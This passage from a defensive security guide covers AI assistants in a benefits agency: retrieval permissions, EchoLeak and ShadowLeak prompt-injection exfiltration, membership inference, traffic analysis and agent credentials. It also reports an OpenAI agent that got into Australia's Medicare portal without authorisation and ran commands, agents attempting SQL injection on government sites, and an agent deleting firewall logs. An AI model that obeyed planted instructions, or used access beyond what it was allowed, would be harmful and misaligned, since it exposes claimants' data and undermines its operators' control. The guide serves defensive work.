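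The acting director had permission to use the tool. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes CISA's description of this access as "short-term and limited". In his letter, he asks what the limits were, whether anyone gave the acting director guidance on them, and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. An agency should be able to answer such questions before it grants an exception. Permission to use a chatbot does not make every document safe to share with it, so a written exception should name the kinds of document it covers and the date it ends.

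An agency that receives an alert about an upload still cannot get the document back. The benefits agency could block uploads to unapproved services from its own computers, but a caseworker with 40 pages of medical evidence to read will look for another way to use those services. An approved assistant that summarises the evidence as well as the public one removes most of her reason to do so.

The agency still needs to look for unapproved tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares what an organisation can detect from different monitoring points. Patterns in encrypted network traffic can suggest which AI agent is running, but only with some probability, and they do not identify the user or program responsible. Monitoring software on the computer can link a connection to a program. If it runs continuously, it also catches agents that start and finish between periodic scans, but it will not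 detect a caseworker photographing her screen with her own phone.

### Retrieval that ignores the case system's rules

Suppose one of the agency's caseworkers claims disability benefits herself. The case system lets only two senior officers open her file, so that her colleagues cannot read about her health. The benefits assistant could expose it like this:

1. Every night, an indexing program copies new documents into the retrieval index. Its account can read all the files, because otherwise the index would have gaps.
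2. The program stores passages from her psychiatric report but does not store the list of people who may read them.
3. A colleague asks the assistant how the office has treated claimants who work part-time while recovering from depression.
4. The retrieval software finds the five closest passages, and one comes from the restricted file. The assistant quotes it in its answer, including her name.

The colleague did nothing wrong, and the case system has no record that she opened the file. Its log shows only the indexing account, which opens every file every night.

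The agency can prevent this by checking permissions at query time. The retrieval software receives the colleague's identity along with her question, finds possible passages, and checks the case system to see which of the source files she may currently open. It discards passages from the other files before sending anything to the model. Giving the model the restricted passage with an instruction to keep it secret would be much weaker, since models do not reliably follow such instructions.

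A cheaper design copies the access lists into the index each night and checks the copies. If a manager restricts a file in the morning, the assistant can keep quoting it until the lists are copied again that night. Access can also be too broad from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

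Checking permissions at query time adds a short delay and can leave the model with too few passages. If four of the five closest passages are off limits, only one remains. The software should find more candidates, perhaps 50, and keep the five closest that the caseworker is allowed to see. Summaries, saved answers and the assistant's notes need the same checks, and each should carry the restrictions of every file used to produce it.

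The check can enforce only the rules that the case system already has. If all caseworkers may open all files, the assistant can retrieve any file for any of them. This may have mattered little when a caseworker had to search by name, but now an innocent question can turn up her neighbour's file. The agency should tighten the permissions in the case system before it connects the assistant.

### EchoLeak and exits nobody counted

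Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the employee did not have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. Copilot would then put confidential details into a link to an outside server, and the program displaying the answer would contact that server automatically.

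Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, another that removed outside links, and a list of approved sites from which its answers could load content. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

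Copilot could not send email, but data could leave through its display. An officer who listed only Copilot's tools would have missed that route. Data could leave through the benefits assistant's display in the same way if that display loaded outside content.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' text strictly apart from internal documents. They say Microsoft's changes reportedly include options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, though it then misses relevant information. A benefits office can't exclude many outside messages, because its assistant's job is to read outsiders' letters. It can more easily block the routes by which data could leave, by showing answers as plain text, loading no images from outside, and letting the assistant's servers contact only addresses on a short list. The office must also check whether any listed service will forward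 a request elsewhere, because EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service that did.

Hosted agents can send data out through connections that the agency cannot see. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that arose when a user connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on the provider's servers and sent the data from there, so the user's own organisation might have had no trace of it. The provider had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and the case is not evidence that anyone's data was actually stolen. An agency that rents an agent should ask who controls the agent's outgoing connections and whether the agency can see a record of them.

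### What a model's weights can reveal

A model memorises a passage if training makes it unusually likely to produce that passage. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised passage. Both are hard to measure because a good model can also finish a sentence it has never seen, such as the standard opening of an official letter.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, distinguished memorisation from good guessing by testing a model on text from before and after its training ended. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, 50 tokens from each Wikipedia passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. It did so for 0.74% of the passages it had trained on and about 0.04% of the newer ones. When it had to produce only 10 tokens, the rates were 7.54% and 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation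 at that length was probably good guessing.

A model may also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of it word for word.

No single memorisation rate applies to all models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, but these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 tests of four hosted models. The tests recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, depending on the model, but most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Popular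 books are a severe test because the same sentences appear on many websites. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google found no personal data in the text its models had memorised, although it could not rule out rates too low for its test to detect.

An attacker may also learn confidential information without extracting any text. In membership inference, he already has a record, such as a tenancy agreement, and tries to find out whether the model trained on it. If the agency fine-tuned the model only on disability claims and he found that the agreement was in the training data, he would learn that the tenant had claimed disability benefits.

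Researchers often score these attacks by the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training record as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test one of the strongest attacks. It scored below 0.7 with the usual training, which uses each text once. For one small model, halving the training data and using each text twice raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between an attack's success on a text and how easily the text could be extracted, so a model that passes one privacy test may fail the other.

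Fine-tuned models are easier targets, which matters more to an agency because its own records would enter the model through fine-tuning. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) scored 0.826 on average across six sets of artificial text. On one of them, it found 19.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, an attacker who tested 1,000 tenancy agreements, 100 of which were in the training data, would get about 20 correct matches and 9 false ones. If he tested 10,000 agreements with the same 100 in the data, the false matches would rise to 99. The attack is therefore more useful for checking someone he already suspects of claiming than for searching a whole town.

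The simplest protection is not to train on claimants' records. An assistant can instead look up a record when it needs one, and the software can check the caseworker's permission each time. The software can't check permissions this way for records the model learned in training, because everyone who uses the model uses all of its weights.

### Differential privacy

If an agency does need to train on personal records, differential privacy can limit how much any one record affects the result. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let M be the training process, which includes some randomness. For any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is

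Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. Leaving δ aside, with ε = 2, including a record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. An attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that a record was in the data could raise that estimate to at most about 7%. An attacker who started at 50% could reach 88%, so the guarantee is less reassuring against someone who already has good information.

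Developers get this guarantee by capping each record's effect on every training step and adding random noise. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-weight model this way, with ε of at most 2.0 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They detected no memorisation when they tested about a million passages from its training data.

This protection greatly reduced accuracy. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without it. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 51.8% and 71.3%. Sinha and colleagues say today's private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

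Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, later tested VaultGemma on passages that appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a somewhat larger model without the protection. This does not contradict VaultGemma's guarantee, which covers each sequence separately and so weakens quickly when text is repeated. For five copies, the limit rises from e^2, or 7.4, to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection.

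A claimant's name, address and diagnosis may appear in dozens of letters, so an agency should ask whether the guarantee covers each letter separately or all of a person's letters together. If it covers only each letter, it may give little protection to the claimants with the longest files, who are often the most seriously ill.

### Topics that show through encryption

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. Someone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi, can look for patterns in these sizes and timings.

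In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal. They sent 28 hosted models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to recognise the money laundering conversations from encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could identify a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic.

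A test on 11,716 background questions is too small to support the projection of no false alarms. Even if none of the questions had set off a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. An observer watching 50,000 ordinary conversations and five on the topic might then get 13 false alarms for one correct match. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, also warns that the precision figures are projections and that real traffic may differ.

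McDonald and Bar Or collected all these results before suppliers introduced fixes. OpenAI and xAI did so in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other suppliers declined or did not reply. The fixes by OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score, which combines missed conversations and false alarms, from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. That is plausible despite the high score, because nearly half the conversations in the original experiment were about money laundering. An attack that does well in such a test can still produce mostly false alarms when the topic is rare.

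Traffic analysis remains a threat to confidentiality. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of six kinds of request a user had made 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. For teams of agents working together, they identified the task from ten possibilities up to 90.7% of the time. They ran the models on their own server and assumed that the observer knew all the possible categories, so the study does not show how well the suppliers' fixes work.

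An observer already knows that a benefits office discusses benefits, so the harm would come from identifying conversations about domestic violence or a fraud investigation. The agency can make this harder by turning off streaming, so that the caseworker waits a few seconds for the whole answer, though an observer could still see roughly how long the answer was. Staff who work from home should also connect through the agency's virtual private network (VPN), which adds another layer of encryption between their Wi-Fi and the agency.

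### What each protection costs

Redaction removes or replaces identifying details before the model reads a document. Software can swap a claimant's name for a code and put the name back into the finished letter. But it will miss some details. If 10,000 documents contain 20 identifying details each and the software catches 99% of those details, 2,000 remain. A person with unusual circumstances, such as the only wheelchair user in a village, may also be identifiable without her name, and the assistant can't assess her claim if those circumstances are removed.

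Supplier terms should say how long the supplier keeps prompts, files and answers, who may read them, and whether the supplier may train on them. A ban on training matters most, because deleting a stored prompt does not remove its contents from the weights of a model already trained on it. Short retention limits what attackers can steal if they break into the supplier's systems. The agency will usually have trouble checking whether the supplier follows these terms.

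Hosting the model inside government systems removes the outside supplier's access to prompts and can shorten the path where outsiders might watch the traffic. The agency then has to buy or rent the hardware, find people to run it, and install security updates itself. It may also have to use a downloadable model, and the downloadable models in the tests described earlier were easier to hijack. Internal hosting doesn't stop employees from seeing a colleague's restricted file if the index is still open to everyone.

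| Protection | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data out | The assistant cannot help with those cases | Whatever staff paste in anyway |
| Redaction | Errors and lost context | Missed names and unusual circumstances |
| Query-time permissions | Integration work and a short delay | Files the case system leaves too open |
| Blocking outbound channels | No live links or free web access | Data sent through approved services |
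| Supplier terms | Negotiation, perhaps a higher price | Data stolen during the retention period |
| Government hosting | Hardware, staff and perhaps a weaker model | Anything exposed by the agency's own mistakes |
| Differential privacy | Lower accuracy and more computing | Details repeated across many records |

Query-time permissions and blocked exits give the benefits agency the most protection relative to their drawbacks, since neither makes the model worse at reading claims. Differential privacy is the least worthwhile for the agency, which can avoid the risk it addresses by not training on claimants' records. A national statistics office that wants to release a model trained on survey answers might reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

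### Choosing protections by impact level

If a leak would do only limited harm, as with internal drafts of public leaflets, an approved hosted service with good supplier terms is enough. The agency should still forbid the supplier from training models on its material, since staff will eventually paste in something more sensitive.

At the moderate level, where most claims information belongs, the agency should add query-time permissions and block every outbound channel the assistant doesn't need. Redaction is worth adding for tasks that don't depend on identity, such as counting the reasons for appeals. A hosted model is still reasonable if the supplier deletes prompts quickly and has fixed the traffic leak.

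At the high level, the agency should first consider leaving the information out. A summary of medical evidence, for example, does not need the addresses of claimants in hiding. If the assistant must process such information, the agency should use a government-controlled system in which the model has no outbound access, keep the files in a separate index, and never train on them. Differential privacy with ε = 2 would be a poor substitute, because even a small chance of revealing such an address is too much.

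California's rules help agencies sort information into these levels. The California Department of General Services requires state bodies to classify the data their generative AI uses and record it in the system's security plan. An agency that has done this can tell from the plan whether a new feature would bring in more sensitive files.

### How a leak first shows

Pasting confidential text into an outside service may set off an alert, as it did at CISA, but the first sign is often something like a decision letter in a style the approved assistant never uses. A retrieval leak tends to surface when a caseworker mentions something she should not know. The agency can find it sooner by creating a restricted file about an invented claimant, containing an unusual phrase, and asking the assistant about that phrase every night from an ordinary caseworker's account.

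An injection that tries to send data out may leave a blocked connection in the network records or a broken image in an answer. Staff usually ignore broken images, so the security team should tell them to report any in the assistant's answers. If a draft for one claimant contains a sentence from another's letter, the model may have memorised it. The agency should check the index before suspecting the model's weights, because a retrieval mistake is more likely and easier to fix.

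An agency cannot detect traffic analysis, because the observer only records data as it passes and does not touch the agency's systems. The agency therefore has to ask its supplier about the fix before staff start using the service.

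## Authentication of people, services and agents

Checking permissions each time the assistant looks something up protects a restricted file only if the software can identify who is asking. Before acting on any request, a system should verify which person, service or agent made it, and on whose authority.

Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorisation decides what they may do. A caseworker may be authorised to correct a claimant's rent but not to approve a payment to herself. A thief with her card and PIN can log in as her, which is a failure of authentication even if her permissions are correct. If the agency mistakenly let her account approve any payment, that would be a failure of authorisation, and a stronger login would not fix it.

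An agent complicates authentication because it acts for someone else, so the system also has to check whether that person had the right to make the request.

### Claimants the agency never meets

When someone first applies for benefits, the agency establishes that she is a real person and that the documents she offers are her own, which is called identity proofing. When she returns, it only has to recognise her. Synthetic faces and voices do the most damage during identity proofing, because a new applicant has no password or key yet.

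In a typical remote identity check, the applicant photographs their driving licence and records a short video of their face, and software compares the two. A fraudster with a picture of somebody else's licence can now generate a video of a matching face that blinks and turns when told to. Playing that video on a screen in front of the phone's camera is called a presentation attack. In an injection attack (unrelated to prompt injection), the fraudster instead uses a virtual camera, a program that passes a video file to the agency's software as if it were live footage. This leaves no screen edge or reflection for the software to detect.

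Telephone checks have a similar weakness. A call handler who recognises a claimant's voice may be hearing a clone made from a recording, and a thief can often find the answers to the claimant's security questions in data stolen from another organisation.

NIST addressed these attacks in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). Whoever runs a remote check must take technical steps to gain confidence that the images come from a real camera, such as checking for virtual cameras or software imitating a phone, and must analyse the applicant's submissions for signs of forgery. Questions about personal history no longer count as verifying an identity. At the highest of the three levels of identity assurance, the applicant must go to a controlled site and deal with a trained staff member. Federal agencies must use phishing-resistant logins for their own employees, such as a card holding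 a secret key that will not work on a fake website.

Software that looks for forgeries will miss some and will also flag some honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them with synthetic faces, and the software detects 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else (illustrative figures). It flags 18 fraudsters and about 200 genuine applicants. If the agency refused everyone the software flagged, it would turn away about 11 honest people for each fraudster. A flag should therefore lead to an appointment at an office, or a home visit for someone who cannot travel.

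A caller using a cloned voice may sound exactly like an existing claimant but probably doesn't have her phone, which gives the agency an inexpensive way to protect her. When a caller asks to change a bank account, the agency can send a message to the telephone number or address it held before the call, and wait a few days before paying into the new account.

### Three ways for the assistant to log in

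Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to read a tenancy agreement and correct the rent on one case. She has permission to edit the 300 cases in her district, out of the agency's 40,000. Unknown to her, the agreement contains a planted instruction to place a payment hold on a different case. The numbers are illustrative.

The quickest way to build the assistant is to give it a shared service account, one login for everybody's requests. The account needs access to all 40,000 cases, because any caseworker might ask about any of them. The assistant reads the agreement, logs in and corrects the rent. If the planted passage works, the assistant also places the hold. The case system accepts both actions, because it checks only what the service account may do and doesn't receive the caseworker's identity. The account's key is usually a fixed string stored on a server. If the agency changes it every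 90 days, someone who steals it on a random day has, on average, about 45 days to use it.

Using the caseworker's own login instead limits the assistant to her 300 cases. The case system will refuse the hold only if the other claimant lives outside her district. But the assistant can now do everything she can, including things nobody meant it to do, such as approving payments. The record will also show that she, not the assistant, placed the hold. The card and PIN no longer give much assurance that a person is at the keyboard, since the assistant keeps working in her session while she is at lunch.

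The third design gives the assistant its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own keys or certificates, and that agents and services prove their identities to each other on every connection. The caseworker logs in with her card, and the assistant proves its identity with its own key. A separate service checks both and issues a credential that names the caseworker and the assistant, permits one change to the rent on one case, and expires after five minutes. The case system therefore accepts the new rent and refuses the hold. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines a way to issue such credentials, with one field for the person and another for the program acting for that person.

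| | Shared service account | Caseworker's own login | Distinct agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases it can change | 40,000 | 300 | 1 |
| Planted hold on another case | Accepted | Accepted if in her district | Refused |
| Name in the case record | Assistant | Caseworker | Both |
| Life of a stolen credential | Until the next key change | Until her session ends | Five minutes |

The three credentials differ in which permissions the case system checks. Let U be the set of actions the caseworker may take, A the set the agency ever wants the assistant to take, and T the set this task requires. With the shared account, the system checks only A, and with her own login, it checks only U. With the narrow credential, it allows an action only if the action is in all three sets, U ∩ A ∩ T.

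Conventional software has to set T from the caseworker's request before the model reads the agreement, as with the program of steps in CaMeL. Otherwise the planted passage could make the model ask for permission to place a hold. A false rent figure can still get through, as it can in CaMeL.

No caseworker is logged in when jobs run overnight, so the credential can instead name the manager who scheduled the job, and the agency can restrict such jobs to preparing drafts. Older case systems may not support these credentials. An agency can put a gateway in front of an old system to check each request, but this works only if nothing can bypass the gateway. It also costs money and adds another component that can fail.

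Despite those drawbacks, the benefits assistant should have its own identity before it can hold payments. Using the caseworker's login is tolerable while the assistant only reads and drafts, if the agency can make the session read-only. A shared account with access to every case is hard to justify whether or not the assistant can hold payments.

### The confused deputy

A distinct identity proves that a request came from the genuine assistant, but in a confused deputy attack, the genuine assistant does the wrong thing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organisation lets the agent approve purchases and write to suppliers and, to avoid delays, gives it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only when it first installs the agent. Over time, other agents start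 to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses carefully worded requests to get it to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do.

The organisation made several separate mistakes, and a better login for the agent would have corrected none of them. Narrower access would have reduced what the attacker could gain. Checking permissions afresh for each request would have helped only if the finance system also checked who or what had started the request, because the agent's own permissions would have allowed every fraudulent payment. The credential has to carry the authority of the person or program that started the request, so that a minor tool without permission to approve payments cannot get one approved through the agent.

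This also applies when one agent relies on another. Suppose the benefits agency adds a payments agent, and the assistant writes "identity confirmed" in a case note. If the payments agent treats that note as proof, anyone who can influence the assistant's notes can influence payments. The payments agent should check the identity record instead. The same guidance would forbid agents from changing their own privileges and allow them to pass authority to another agent only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

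Passing on the caseworker's authority does not prevent every misuse, however. In the tenancy example, the planted passage takes effect during her own session, so the request for a hold appears to come from her. If she is allowed to place holds, the request will pass a permission check even though she never wanted it. The restriction to a single task stops the request, as would a design that keeps documents away from the tools.

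### How an email address became a login

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations, including government departments, use to handle staff requests and run office procedures. In January 2026 the security firm AppOmni published details of BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), a flaw that its researcher Aaron Costello had found in the software. It let someone without an account act as any user whose email address they knew.

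ServiceNow lets employees talk to its virtual assistant from other chat programs. To connect, the outside program had to present a secret value, but the value was the same for every customer. The program then gave an email address, and ServiceNow linked the conversation to the employee with that address without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. Costello used an administrator's address to reach an AI agent that could create records, and had it create a new account with full administrator rights.

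ServiceNow fixed the flaw in the systems it hosts in October 2025. It said it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install the update.

An email address identifies a person but doesn't prove who is using it, because other people can easily learn it. The shared secret was meant to show that the request came from a trusted program, but anyone with one customer's copy could impersonate such a program to all the other customers. Neither mistake was specific to AI. However, an impostor might have been able to read only a few answers from a simple chatbot, while the agent could give him control of the whole system.

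A benefits agency that lets staff reach its assistant from a chat program has the same kind of link to secure. The officer can ask the supplier whether customers share any keys, and what an employee must do before the software connects her chat account to her work account. Logging in once with her card would be enough. The officer should also remove any ready-made agents that can create accounts.

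### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST took up these questions in February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project with technology companies to show how existing standards for logins and permissions could work for agents. Its questions include how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action and how to tie the agent's identity to the human it acts for. The comment period closed on 2 April.

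The paper poses questions and sets no requirements, so an agency cannot use it to test whether a supplier complies. An officer buying an AI assistant should therefore have the contract require a separate identity for each agent, credentials that name the user and expire within minutes, and a permission check on every call. She can tell the supplier that the underlying standards already exist.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

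An agency can issue credentials to its own agents, but other people's agents also visit its websites. In late September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. Services Australia runs this public website, which produces reports on the use of Medicare, the national health scheme.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's account. OpenAI's researchers had set the agent to look into public spending on medicines. It tried different techniques to get the information, gained unauthorised access and reached both public and non-public files. The government had no evidence that the agent had obtained personal information or reached the rest of Services Australia's network.

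Within days, security researchers questioned whether the agent had needed to break in at all. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports on old copies of the site's code in the Internet Archive. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also turned on guest access, which signed in every visitor automatically without a password. The portal's code sent anyone using the statistics service to the guest endpoint, the server address that handled guests' requests.

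The old code also suggested innocent explanations for two of the government's other points. It listed internal file paths to any visitor. The portal had also saved a temporary image whenever someone asked for a chart, which might explain the files the agent had written to the server. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

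In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation, and apologised. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had suspected the breaches since mid-August but waited to tell the government because it wanted to give a full account. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead.

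Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November give the best description so far of what the agent did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to Services Australia. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or passwords. Services Australia's security team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

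The email weakens the most innocent reading of the archived code. A visitor who asks for a chart may cause the server to save an image, but creating a test file and reading it back looks like a test of whether the server will carry out a visitor's commands. The archive evidence still explains why the agent needed no password. Both accounts can be true, because the site let everyone in as a guest and the agent then used guest access to do things no guest should have been able to do. So the portal had no real authentication, and its limits on unidentified visitors were too weak. Neither side had published the agent's activity logs when Martin was writing, and the email is OpenAI's description of its own model.

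Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have noticed the breach by itself, and called it "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI's warning went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and the security team found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

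The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also tells agencies to reduce old technology and limit the systems they expose to the internet. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which summarises press reports, says OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

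AI agents also appear to have attempted SQL injection against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada while looking for public data (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*). Researchers linked some of the agents to OpenAI. The attempt on the Department of Education failed.

### Endpoints left open by habit

The Medicare portal had been open for so long that its openness probably no longer seemed like a decision. That may have caused little trouble while nearly all its visitors were people choosing reports from a menu. Most people who want a spending figure give up or telephone when a website refuses them. An agent can try another address or another form of request within seconds, and it may do so even when nobody intended an attack.

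Requiring a login on every page would be the wrong response. Medicare statistics are meant for the public, so researchers and journalists should not need an account to read them. A login also would not have fixed the flaw, since anyone who registered could have sent the server the same instructions.

Public access should instead be limited to public information. The agency can prepare its standard reports in advance and publish them as ordinary files, so anonymous visitors never run a program on the server that holds anything else. If visitors need to build their own tables, the software should accept only choices from fixed lists, and the account it runs under should be unable to read program files or create new ones outside its own temporary folder.

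An officer can find these endpoints by listing every address that responds without a login and asking who decided to allow that, and when. If she is told "it has always been like that", she should look more closely. Guest accounts deserve particular attention because server logs may show a guest session as a successful login, although it identifies nobody. She should also read the code her site sends to visitors' browsers and its old versions in the Internet Archive, as outsiders did with the Medicare portal.

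An agency cannot rely on visiting agents to identify themselves truthfully. A well-behaved agent may give its name and owner, but any program can copy those details. Without a credential that the agency can check, an agent's request deserves the same trust as one from any stranger.

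## Nonrepudiation of actions and decisions

The case system uses a valid credential to identify who is making a request when it arrives. A year later, a tribunal may need to know who put a claimant's payments on hold, and it has to rely on whatever evidence the agency kept. Nonrepudiation requires evidence strong enough that whoever performed the act cannot credibly deny it to a third party such as the tribunal.

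Nonrepudiation is control AU-10 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current text, which calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions. Each agency chooses the actions, but FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires them to include at least adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. Thieves can steal keys, so no evidence is irrefutable, and an officer should aim for evidence that is very hard to dispute.

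NIST's explanation of the control, copied in myctrl.tools' *AU-10 Non-Repudiation*, covers authors who disown a document, senders and receivers who deny a message, and signatories who deny signing. An AI assistant has no reason to deny anything, but a caseworker who approved a wrongful hold might, as might a claimant who regrets a request, a supplier whose model malfunctioned, or the agency itself. The evidence therefore has to convince people who do not trust the agency.

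The federal catalogue includes AU-10 only in its set of controls for high-impact systems. Under the illustrative ratings used earlier, the benefits assistant would need it once it could hold payments, but not as a drafting aid. At TAMU-CC, a public university in Texas, *AU-10 Non-Repudiation* applies the control to every university system that contains controlled or confidential information, which would cover both versions of the assistant. The federal cut-off is tolerable for the drafting aid because a caseworker still makes each decision under her own name.

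### Why an agent's actions are hard to prove

The assistant may act for 200 caseworkers in a day. If the case record shows only "assistant" beside a hold, any of the 200 can deny having asked for it. A credential that names both the caseworker and the assistant shows who made the request, but it expires within minutes, so the agency has to store a copy with the record of the action to preserve the proof.

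An agent can also destroy evidence. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs in the same message, and the agent deletes the logs. When investigators question him, the logs that might have shown what he was hiding are gone, and the deletion is recorded under the agent's identity. He can claim that he asked only for the patch, or that "clean up" meant compressing old files. To answer these claims, the organisation needs a record of his exact request, linked to his login and stored where the agent cannot change it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring human approval before any logs are deleted.

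Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents share a task. For example, one agent might retrieve an outdated policy page, another might conclude from it that a claimant's payments should stop, and a third might place the hold. Each agent's log shows it working normally, and if different suppliers run the agents, each can blame the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend one unified log of everything agents send each other. Each agent should also sign what it passes on and attach the same task number, so that an investigator can find which agent introduced the outdated page.

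Repeating the task will not show what the assistant did either. An auditor who doubts a conventional benefits calculation can run it again with the same figures and get the same answer. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Small differences in the context or in outside data can also change the result. Suppose the assistant would place a wrongful hold in 5% of runs. The chance that 20 reruns would include no such hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Neither a clean set of reruns nor a single rerun with a wrongful hold can therefore prove whether the assistant placed the original hold.

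Developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose the most likely token, but the supplier may have withdrawn that model before the appeal. Reruns are still useful for estimating how common a fault is, but the agency needs a record made on the day to prove what happened then.

### What mutual TLS can prove

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, usually requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client must do so too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using mutual TLS for every call between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS works well against impostors, but it does not prove to a third party what a client requested.

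When the assistant connects to the case system, the current version of the protocol works roughly like this:

1. The assistant picks a secret number x and sends g^x, a value from which nobody can feasibly work out x. The case system picks y and sends g^y.
2. Each side signs the opening exchange, including these two values, with its own long-term secret key. The signatures show each side that it is dealing with the right program.
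3. Both sides calculate the same secret, g^(xy), and derive the same session keys from it.
4. They use the session keys to encrypt every later message and to attach a tag that reveals tampering.

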